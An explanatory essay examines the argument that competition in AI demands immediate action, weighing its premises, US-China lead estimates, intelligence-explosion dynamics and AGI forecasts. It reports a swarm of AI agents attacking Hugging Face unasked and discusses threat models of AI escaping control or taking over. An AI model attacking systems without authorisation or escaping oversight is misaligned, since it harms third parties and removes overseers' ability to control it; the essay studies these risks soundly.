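# The argument that an AI race demands immediate action

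## The argument and its five premises

The urgency argument is the claim that competition to develop artificial intelligence (AI) requires major action within a few years. Presidents and legislators make this argument, as do the heads of AI companies and campaigners who want to stop those companies' research. Some want governments to remove obstacles to faster development, others want courts or treaties to restrain it, and a less vocal group mostly wants help in place for people whose jobs may disappear. They all believe that the chance to influence the outcome will soon be gone.

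Nearly every version of the argument uses three terms. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI at least as capable as skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work, and *superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Writers define these terms differently. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) counts a system as AGI only if it matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against five AI companies, requires only "most or all" domains. A looser definition makes it easier to predict an early arrival, so two people who both say "AGI by 2030" may be forecasting different things.

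The best-known statement of the argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, Aschenbrenner wrote, China was still in contention, and "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the passage as the essence of the view they oppose. Aschenbrenner's remedy was a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and electricity capacity, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. (Shortly afterwards Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres.)

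The U.S. government soon took up the idea of a race. In its 2024 report to Congress, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, after the wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb. In July 2025 the White House called its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the plan's opening, which describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance". The race described there is for more than AGI. According to the plan, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

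In September 2026, President Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew opposite conclusions from the AI race. On September 13 a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins" (ABC11, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). The day before, Amodei had called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His deadline was much shorter than politicians usually give. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) could take over the entire internet. He gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

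### Three meanings of "act now"

For Aschenbrenner, the Commission and the White House, acting now means going faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum divide this into two policies. A country avoids any rule that would slow its own frontier development, and it tries to slow its competitors, for example by restricting their access to advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson give blunt examples of the first policy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the United States must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. Senator Ted Cruz wanted no "European style regulations". The worry about falling behind is bipartisan. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that a country behind on AI will be behind everywhere.

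The argument has also long been used as a sales pitch. Transformer recounts a New Yorker report that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials about China in 2017. Altman told them that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way and that OpenAI would fall behind without billions in public money. One official later concluded that the story was just a pitch. That is a reason to ask for evidence when a company says immediate action is needed, though it doesn't settle whether the claim is true nine years later.

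The second meaning is restraint, which covers a wide range of proposals, and Amodei's is among the milder ones. His September plan asks companies to admit outside evaluators with employee-like access, then companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on pace, and finally governments to seek a deal with authoritarian states. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports that Altman quickly committed to the evaluators and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." But Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

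The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, thinks this is far too little. In July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, which Lifland (2026) wrote for the group, calls for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then bargaining with China for an international slowdown. Development would resume only if both the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless. Lifland also tested Amodei's proposal to wait 60 to 90 days before a new AI model may help build better ones. In the group's own model, with wide uncertainty, that delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. So even people who agree on the danger and on the need to slow down disagree by many years about how long the delay should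 be.

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They are suing under California's law against unfair business practices and claim that the companies are creating a public nuisance, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) explains. The lawyers at Platkin LLP and their co-counsel first cite past events, such as the July attack, which OpenAI took days to discover. They then argue that the companies are close to a point where AI improves itself without human intervention and escapes control, and conclude that "Defendants must be stopped."

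Much of the case consists of quotations from the AI companies' own executives, such as Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". These quotations are good evidence of what the executives believe, or once believed, but weaker evidence of the danger itself. Some are also old, including two of Altman's from 2015.

Several states have also sought limits on AI development. Claims Journal reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. It also reports that eight states sued in October, seeking, among other things, an order against self-improving models that OpenAI cannot show to be aligned with human values. After Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had further safeguards.

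The third meaning, preparing society, gets fewer headlines. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asks governments to track job losses from AI much more closely, offer wage insurance (payments to people who have to take a worse-paid job) and reward employers who avoid layoffs. If AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, he would add long-term income support for a large part of the workforce. ABC11 reports that Barack Obama gave fellow Democrats similar advice in September, telling them to work out where job losses would hit and how to respond.

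Amodei appears under all three headings, since the November essay also supports maintaining export controls against China. He can hold all three positions coherently, but this means readers learn very little from "we must act now" until someone specifies the action.

### The premises

Without its remedies, the argument looks like this:

1. Rivals are in a race: they are competing towards a shared goal, and arriving first brings a prize that later arrivals cannot get.
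2. The decisive systems may arrive within a few years. (These may be AGI, superintelligence, or some other AI powerful enough to settle the matter.)
3. Their effects follow quickly.
4. The outcome cannot be undone.
5. The proposed action works only if it begins now.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four assumptions behind racing that overlap with these premises: that AGI is feasible soon; that whoever controls it while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals; that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage; and that somebody else is racing or likely to. Their second assumption covers premises 3 and 4. Their third is a judgement about which winner would be worse.

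Premise 5 has no counterpart on their list, and advocates often leave it unstated, as if it followed from the other four. It doesn't follow, because a disaster can be near, fast and permanent while the proposed remedy would work just as well next year, or would no longer work at all. Amodei is unusual in arguing for the premise directly. *Policy on the AI Exponential* bases its argument on lead time, the gap between starting an action and its taking effect. Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI can go from a toy to something like a country's worth of geniuses. A case for acting now also needs a reason for not having acted sooner, which *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach safety researchers much, and compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

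The versions of the argument lean on different premises:

| Proposed action | 1. Race | 2. Soon | 3. Fast effects | 4. Irreversible | 5. Only if begun now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up to reach AGI first | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: a rival dominates for good | Yes |
| Speed up to spread American AI | Yes | No | Yes, for existing AI | Partly: standards stick | Yes |
| Restrain development | No | Yes | Yes | Yes: loss of control or mass death | Yes |
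| Prepare society | No | Yes | Yes, on jobs | No | Yes |

The second row is included because some of the people who most want to win do not believe AGI is close. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissing imminent AGI as a distraction. It also quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defining victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Evidence that AGI is decades away would refute Aschenbrenner's version of the argument but not this one.

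A single company with no competitors could still lose control of a system it did not understand, so the case for restraint does not depend on a race. In the argument, competition explains why companies won't stop by themselves. ABC News reports that Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race". Competition is also an obstacle, because a rival who keeps going can defeat the purpose of stopping. The more firmly someone believes premise 1, the better they can explain the danger, but the less they can expect from stopping unilaterally. The plaintiffs in San Francisco are also partly protected against doubts about premise 2, because their suit includes harm that AI agents have already done.

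The fourth column is ambiguous about what cannot be undone. People who want to speed up mean Chinese dominance, while people who want to stop mean humanity losing control of its machines, whoever built them. These are separate predictions, and evidence for one may not support the other.

Preparation depends least on the argument's premises. A wage-insurance scheme can be worth having ready even if unemployment is temporary and nobody knows who is ahead in the AI race.

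### Why 17% is the wrong answer

Suppose that someone finds each of the five premises probable and gives each a 70% chance of being true. If the premises are independent, so that learning the truth of one tells you nothing about the others, the chance that all five hold is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

or about 17%. Every step is more likely than not, and yet the full argument probably fails. On the same assumptions restraint, which can do without the race, comes out at 24%, and preparation, with three premises, at 34%.

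The calculation is a useful corrective to a story in which each step sounds plausible, but it wrongly treats the premises as independent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that expecting an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research and so produces better AI, supports both the assumption that AGI is feasible soon and the assumption that it gives whoever controls it a decisive advantage. Of the five premises, this expectation supports 2, 3 and 4.

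Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Say that there is an even chance of an intelligence explosion. If it happens, premises 2, 3 and 4 each have a 95% chance of being true, and if it doesn't, each has 45%. Averaged over the two cases, each premise still stands at exactly 70%. But the chance that all three hold is now

0.5 × 0.95³ + 0.5 × 0.45³ ≈ 0.47,

where independence gave 0.34. Multiply by 0.7 twice more, for premises 1 and 5, and the total is 23% instead of 17%.

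That correction is fairly modest. Disagreement about the explosion itself has a larger effect. If everything else stays fixed, a reader who thinks the explosion is 10% likely ends up at 8% for the whole argument, while a reader who thinks it is 90% likely ends up at 38%. Most of the gap between these two readers comes from that one belief, even though they will seem to disagree about timelines, the speed of the effects and whether the outcome is permanent.

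Dependence between the premises can also lower the probability that all five are true. If the decisive systems are only a year away, premise 2 holds, but a treaty or power station that takes three years will arrive too late, so premise 5 fails. If rivals are closely matched, premise 1 looks strong but a lasting lead looks less likely. If each premise has a 70% probability and nothing is known about how they depend on one another, the probability that all five are true could be anywhere from zero to 70%. Narrowing that range requires estimating the probability of each premise *given* the ones before it, which is harder than judging each alone.

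The proposed action could be wise even if the five premises are unlikely to all be true, because a small chance of a very large loss can justify a precaution. Some of the proposed actions also have other reasons behind them. For example, a court could find that AI agents that break into other people's computers are a public nuisance without accepting any claim about superintelligence.

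## Whether there is a race and whether the winner would keep the lead

Countries often compete without racing. They compete for exports, tourists and scientists, and no country ever wins these contests for good. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that there is no GDP race either, because no level of GDP counts as winning. The first premise of the urgency argument therefore depends on whether the competitors share a goal, whether there is a finish line (a point at which somebody has clearly reached that goal), and whether the first to arrive gets a prize.

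Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can identify only one suitable finish line for an AI race, a decisive strategic advantage, by which they mean "complete world domination". Many politicians who talk about winning probably mean something less extreme. But losing would then be less frightening too, because the winner could not dominate all the other nations combined, and they might eventually catch up.

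### Most technologies have no winner

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an Astral Codex Ten post written before GPT-5 was released, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that most technologies aren't races. Thomas Edison perhaps won the electricity race and got rich, but the balance of power between countries didn't change, and every developed country now has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford made fortunes from cars, but Toyota caught up. The famous founders in computing were mostly American, yet the centre of chip manufacturing is now in Taiwan.

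Alexander compares AI with two weapons. The atomic bomb is a threshold weapon, which a country either has or doesn't have. When the United States built the stealth bomber, its rivals still had planes, but theirs were easier to detect on radar. Alexander thinks AI resembles the stealth bomber, because a country that is two years behind has slightly worse AI rather than none. The exception would be a system that crosses some threshold and then improves itself explosively.

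Some people say that AI is just another technology and that fears of losing control of it are overblown, but also that America can't slow down for safety because it has to win. These claims are hard to reconcile. If AI is an ordinary technology, coming second does little harm and there is time to be careful. If AI improves so fast that coming second is fatal, its makers are very likely to lose control of it, because they would have no chance to fix one version before the next arrived. Everyone Alexander knew who expected such a sudden takeoff thought it would end badly.

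The dilemma works against people who hold both opinions, but it is weaker against someone who thinks AI capability comes in degrees and that the differences matter a lot. Alexander concedes that a lead could "tip the balance of a badly timed war", and being two years behind means more now than it did when he wrote. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) reports that the length of the software tasks AI can do, measured by how long they take a person, doubles about every four months. At that rate, two years is six doublings, so a model that far behind could do one-hour tasks when the leader could do 64-hour tasks, a much larger gap than "slightly worse" suggests.

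The White House's version of the race, in which the largest AI ecosystem sets the world's standards, also avoids the dilemma, but the winner's advantage may not last. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI products have few network effects, which make a social network more useful to each member as others join. Customers switch between models for cost and convenience, and AI companies trade places on the leaderboards from month to month. Arbel and Tokson admit that there are strong arguments on both sides and that lasting advantages might still emerge. If popularity does settle standards, the country with the best models may not win. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on platforms such as Hugging Face.

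### What the competitors want

The leading American AI companies openly say they are building AGI or something like it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote Altman as "confident we know how to build AGI" and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as expecting human-level AI in three to five years. Altman and Amodei have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies getting there first. These companies are also competing closely with one another. By scaling01's dates, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came out 30 days apart in the summer of 2026.

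According to Chan, Chinese policymakers want AI used in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, and are not aiming for AGI. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one that many industries use and improve on. Chinese companies mostly compete by making models cheap and efficient, getting people to use them, and putting AI into physical machines. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Transformer adds that the government's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The state also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a serious government AGI project would need to do.

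Large American technology companies plan to spend far more than Alibaba. Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. When Chan testified in April 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion that year.

But Chinese companies' low spending may not reflect what they want, since they have less access to advanced chips and capital. Chan thinks their focus on efficiency comes largely from necessity. DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about trying to achieve AGI. Some Chinese companies are also finding it easier to raise money. The U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), notes that Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, went public in January at a value of $7 billion and was worth about $65 billion by mid-July.

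Even Beijing's position is open to interpretation. China's latest five-year plan, from March 2026, mentions exploring paths to "general artificial intelligence", but the wording is too vague to settle the matter. Transformer reads its caution as a sign that the government hasn't committed itself to any approach. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, sees signs in the same plan that China is shifting towards a push for AGI. The only Chinese programme that Chan compares to the Manhattan Project is for semiconductors, but China could still decide to pursue AGI once it has its own advanced chips.

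In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concluded that no race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between companies and countries, and many of the best models were open-weight, meaning that their developers had published the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware could run them. A government that expected AGI to bring world domination would be unlikely to let its companies give the models away. This is decent evidence that governments were not racing, but weaker evidence that companies were not. A company that is behind has commercial reasons to give its model away, and American companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars without waiting for government money.

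The American companies and perhaps a few Chinese ones share a goal, but there is little evidence that the Chinese state shares it. The two countries also lead in different areas. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the competition in eight layers. It rates China as dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices and ahead in energy, and the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in chips, cloud computing and digital applications. It rates the two sides as level in AI models. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that surveys of AI adoption in the two countries contradict one another, so it is unclear which country leads in putting AI to use.

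### Who gains from talk of a race

AI companies have long found the race useful. Altman's 2017 pitch to intelligence officials was an early example, and Transformer describes many others. When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the Cambridge Analytica data scandal in 2018, he warned that restricting American work on things like facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentions China more than 30 times and asks for, among other things, looser copyright rules for training data.

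Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of that firm, said that policymakers who start out in favour of regulation move to "we need to beat the Chinese" once he brings up China, according to Responsible Statecraft. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a WIRED report that a group backed by tech figures paid influencers to present China as a technological threat. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* traces the use of the arms race as an argument against regulation to the mid-2010s. A review by He and Heeks of the literature on an "AI cold war" found critics who say that the story exaggerates China's abilities and serves technology firms and defence contractors.

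Companies can also use the race to justify opposite policies, depending on what they sell. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips out of China so that democracies stay ahead. Nvidia, which designs the chips, told the government that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

The story of a race can be true even if some of the people promoting it profit from it. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates of the race are sincere. It also discloses that its main funder, then called Open Philanthropy, funded two of the research organisations that helped to shape the Biden administration's policy on chips, so the critics have connections too. Lobbying can also be evidence of real competition. In Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argued that American chief executives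 would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models, most of the best of which are Chinese, unless they saw them as a serious threat.

But that threat is to their revenue, and a company can lose customers to a cheap rival without anyone coming close to dominating the world. Given the companies' self-interest, it is sensible to give their statements about the race little weight and look at what outsiders can check, such as how far ahead the leaders are and how long their advantages last.

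### How a lead of months could become decisive

A lead of a few months normally means little. The main reason to think that it could mean everything in AI is the intelligence explosion, which would work roughly like this:

1. The leading company's AI becomes good enough to do most of the work of AI research.
2. The company runs thousands of copies, which find better training methods and build a better model.
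3. The better model is also a better researcher, so the next improvement takes less time.
4. A rival reaches the first step some months later, but the leader has meanwhile gone through several more generations of AI.
5. The leader uses the difference to gain weapons, cyberattacks or industrial growth that the rival cannot answer, and does so before the rival catches up.

Suppose, for illustration, that the first generation takes six months, each later one takes half as long as the one before, and a rival starts the same process seven months after the leader. The leader's head start is at first worth about one generation. The leader finishes new generations after 6, 9 and 10.5 months, so by month 11 it has completed three, while the rival won't finish its first until month 13. If the pattern continued without limit, the leader would complete infinitely many generations within a year, since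 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … adds up to 12. Something would stop it before then, but the lead could already be huge.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that each generation takes less time than the last. If every generation takes six months, the rival stays about one generation behind indefinitely. If each takes longer than the last because the easy ideas run out, the rival's seven-month delay amounts to less and less progress.

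Arbel and Tokson expect something like the last case. Diminishing returns are normal in technology, and AI models have tended to improve by similar amounts each time their developers multiply the computing power, so every further step takes a larger increase in computing power. They argue that unless self-improvement brings exponential returns, rivals will soon catch up once their own systems start improving themselves. But exponential growth at a constant rate would only keep the leader ahead by the same factor. That factor would grow only if the growth itself sped up.

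Computing power and training time also limit how fast research can go. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, according to Epoch AI, partly because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. A thousand artificial researchers could have a thousand ideas overnight and then have to wait for the same chips to test them. A large training run can also take months. But better algorithms let researchers do more with the chips they have, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that such gains might be self-reinforcing even if additional computing power brings diminishing returns. Nobody knows whether these gains would outweigh the limits on chips and time.

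In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that AI was speeding up AI research perhaps noticeably, but not in a game-changing way, and expected that to change within a few years. In September Amodei was already citing the speed-up as a reason for a slowdown. Companies with more chips gain more from it, because they can run more copies of the best models. That could widen the gap between companies even if their shares of the world's computing power stayed the same.

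If the explosion happens anyway, the leader then has to turn research into physical power, which takes factories, materials and electricity. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an analysis of earlier general-purpose technologies by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think it rather unlikely that anyone will quickly turn AI into military dominance. On that view, strength still depends mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. China is good at this kind of industrial production. Chan reports that it added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025 and has built the equivalent of the whole American grid in four years.

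Nuclear weapons are probably the most serious obstacle. A country with far worse AI can still destroy its rival's cities. Arbel and Tokson observe that many of China's nuclear systems are not on any network, which makes them hard to disable with a cyberattack. But this protection may not last. AI could make missiles and submarines much easier to find, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn, and a government that could find all of its rival's might be tempted to strike first.

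Their main doubt about domination is that there may be no level of AI that dominates the level just below it. Level 30, for example, might dominate level 15 but not level 29. The leader would then need to be very far ahead, and the others would have strong reason to prevent that by stealing the model, sabotaging the project or even bombing the data centre. To win, a country must also keep control of its own AI, which an intelligence explosion makes harder because it leaves less time to test each generation.

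Arbel and Tokson argue that the only lasting way to win a military AI race would be to conquer the competitor, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission. In their view, the idea of a finish line hides this, and anyone who wants such a victory should say so openly instead of talking about speed.

An intelligence explosion is therefore the best candidate for a finish line, but it would have to be fast, get past several bottlenecks and leave the AI's owners in charge. Without one, AI competition looks much more like Alexander's example of stealth bombers.

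### How long the lead is

Researchers usually estimate the leader's head start by giving many models the same tests, combining the results into one score, and finding how long ago the best American model had the score that the best Chinese model has now. The estimates vary a great deal. The main ones come from two comparisons by the research group Epoch AI, a government evaluation by CAISI (2026), and calculations scaling01 made after the Chinese company Moonshot announced its model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

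| What is compared | Estimate by | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese models since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Closed and open-weight models since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, on DeepSeek's choice of tests | DeepSeek's figures, in CAISI | About 2 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026, on Epoch's index | scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
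| Kimi K3, July 2026, on the Artificial Analysis index | scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Time for China to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview | scaling01, forecast | About 11 months (9 to 14) |

CAISI borrows its method from school examinations. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question, then estimates an ability *θ* for every model and a difficulty *δ* for every task. The probability that a model solves a task is

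1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

which is one half when ability and difficulty are equal. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, a difference that multiplies the odds by more than 12. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's own tests showed a much smaller gap than CAISI's, and the choice of tests explains most of the difference. DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on a public mathematics contest. On PortBench, a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or not, but this is harder with tests they have never seen. CAISI is part of the US government, which would like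 to be ahead, but it committed to its set of tests beforehand, so it could not pick the ones that favored American models.

How close Kimi K3 appears to the frontier can depend heavily on the choice of tests. Axios reported that at launch it tied GPT-5.6 Sol in a popular ranking of text models and beat the standard version of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which had been at the frontier only weeks earlier. scaling01 points out that the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published included none on hacking, biology or long documents and no serious test of mathematics. On the difficult FrontierMath problems, the model was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American institutes, found the model significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks.

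Hacking and research ability matter far more for a decisive advantage than making attractive web pages, the task on which Kimi K3 came first. By that standard, the American lead is larger than it appeared from the headlines. But scaling01 also found that Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI experiments run faster on chips, a skill that would speed up AI research.

A lead measured in months is hard to interpret. Epoch AI puts the gap between open-weight and closed models at four months, or 8 points on its index, but OpenAI took more than eight months to make a gain of about that size, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The same lag in months also means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months, a model seven months behind can do tasks less than a third as long as the leader can.

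All these estimates rely on models that outsiders can test, which is a serious limitation. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Kimi K3 scored far below the estimate for Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview doesn't affect calculations of how long ago American models were as good as Kimi K3 is now. It matters only for forecasts of when a Chinese model will match it. scaling01 suspects that American companies have been holding back their strongest models because of legal uncertainty over the models' hacking and weapons-related abilities. If so, the gap between publicly available American and Chinese models would shrink even if the real gap didn't.

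Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks they do much less safety testing, and that this alone could add another month to the real gap. On broad tests, a reasonable estimate for mid-2026 is that China was four to eight months behind in public models and perhaps close to a year behind the best models American companies had built.

### How followers catch up, and what slows them

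The simplest way for a competitor to catch up is to read the leader's published research. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Even when the leader doesn't publish its methods, knowing that an approach works helps competitors a great deal. OpenAI revealed very little about how it had built o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, but the model's release in September 2024 showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a rival, R1, within four months. Arbel and Tokson conclude that the leader's progress often speeds up its competitors too, so going faster does not necessarily widen its lead.

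Companies can also learn directly from a rival's model through distillation, which means training a weaker model on large numbers of answers from a stronger one. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used around 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Epoch AI estimates that this may have given MiniMax some 100 billion tokens (roughly, pieces of words) to train on, while about 4 billion can be enough to distil DeepSeek's R1.

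Distillation has real but limited benefits. Epoch AI thinks it might let a company come close to the frontier with several times less computing power, though the evidence is patchy and the saving is probably less than tenfold. Small models also can't learn everything from larger ones. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, while a model distilled from it with about 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models can do well on particular benchmarks and disappoint elsewhere, which would fit the suggestion in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. Chan adds that distillation doesn't fully explain China's progress, because Chinese laboratories have also published innovations that American researchers recognise.

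Open weights make copying even easier, for both American and Chinese companies. DeepSeek built some smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama models, and Meta later reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had done so well. Theft would be the quickest way to copy a model, and could wipe out a lead overnight if the thieves had the chips and skill to use what they stole. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that most observers rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where level five can withstand the best-resourced state attackers.

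Followers have the most trouble matching the leaders' chips. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. Copying and distillation help a company with fewer chips keep up, but to overtake richer rivals it would have to invent better methods faster than they do. Those rivals can run more experiments, hire more of the best researchers, and read their competitors' papers. Epoch therefore doubts that more efficient methods can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, but doesn't rule it out.

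Arbel and Tokson argue that knowledge leaks, and the best counterexamples they find are stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the most advanced chips. Leads in both have lasted for decades because they depend on factories, huge investments and skills that nobody can write down. Arbel and Tokson think AI is different because its advances spread through papers, public access to the models and researchers who change jobs. That is true of the models, but the chips that train them come from the kind of industry in which leads last.

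Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chinese factories can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines from the Dutch company ASML, so they print their best chips by going over the same layer several times with older equipment, which ruins more chips and makes each one more expensive. IT Brief New Zealand reports a debate in which a speaker quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the chip bans were the problem and that "money has never been the problem for us."

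The controls also have a drawback for the country that imposes them. Chan says Beijing decided to build an almost complete chip industry of its own because of them, so they may slow Chinese AI now and speed up Chinese chipmaking later. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 domestic chips made up nearly 41% of it. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, though commercial use is probably years away. Chinese companies also get around the controls by smuggling chips and renting computing power abroad.

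In April, Epoch AI thought the gap between American and Chinese models was unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years, but found the longer run much harder to predict. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap may be widening. This is a problem for Americans who want to speed up because they think AGI is near. Unless somebody steals the models, the American lead looks safest in the years when they most fear losing it. Someone who expects AGI only in the late 2030s has more reason to fear that China will catch up, but also has more time to do something about it.

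## How soon the decisive systems might arrive

Published estimates of when AGI will arrive run from next year to the next century. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, cover four kinds of forecast: expert surveys, forecasting platforms, models based on computing power, and extrapolated trends. (Language models drafted most of the review and its four authors checked it.)

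### Four kinds of forecast

Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 when machines would outperform people, repeating a survey from the year before. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts, whose answers from June 2026 appear in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Repeated surveys show how experts change their minds in response to news, but nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied a small number of old predictions and found that forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the prediction.

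Platforms such as Metaculus let anyone submit forecasts, which they pool and score for accuracy. This works well for short-term questions with clear answers. For AGI, the platform has to choose a verifiable event, and that event is usually easier to achieve than AGI as most people understand it. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the platforms' forecast dates for AGI earlier than those from surveys.

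Forecasts based on computing power start from the brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation a brain does, how much it would take to train a machine to match it, and when somebody could afford that much. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude. If the estimate used is too low by a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings, and the computing power a developer can afford doubles every two and a half years, the error moves the date by 25 years. If that computing power instead grows fivefold a year, roughly the rate for the largest AI models since 2010, the error moves the date by only about four years. The result therefore depends heavily on how long developers can keep increasing their spending.

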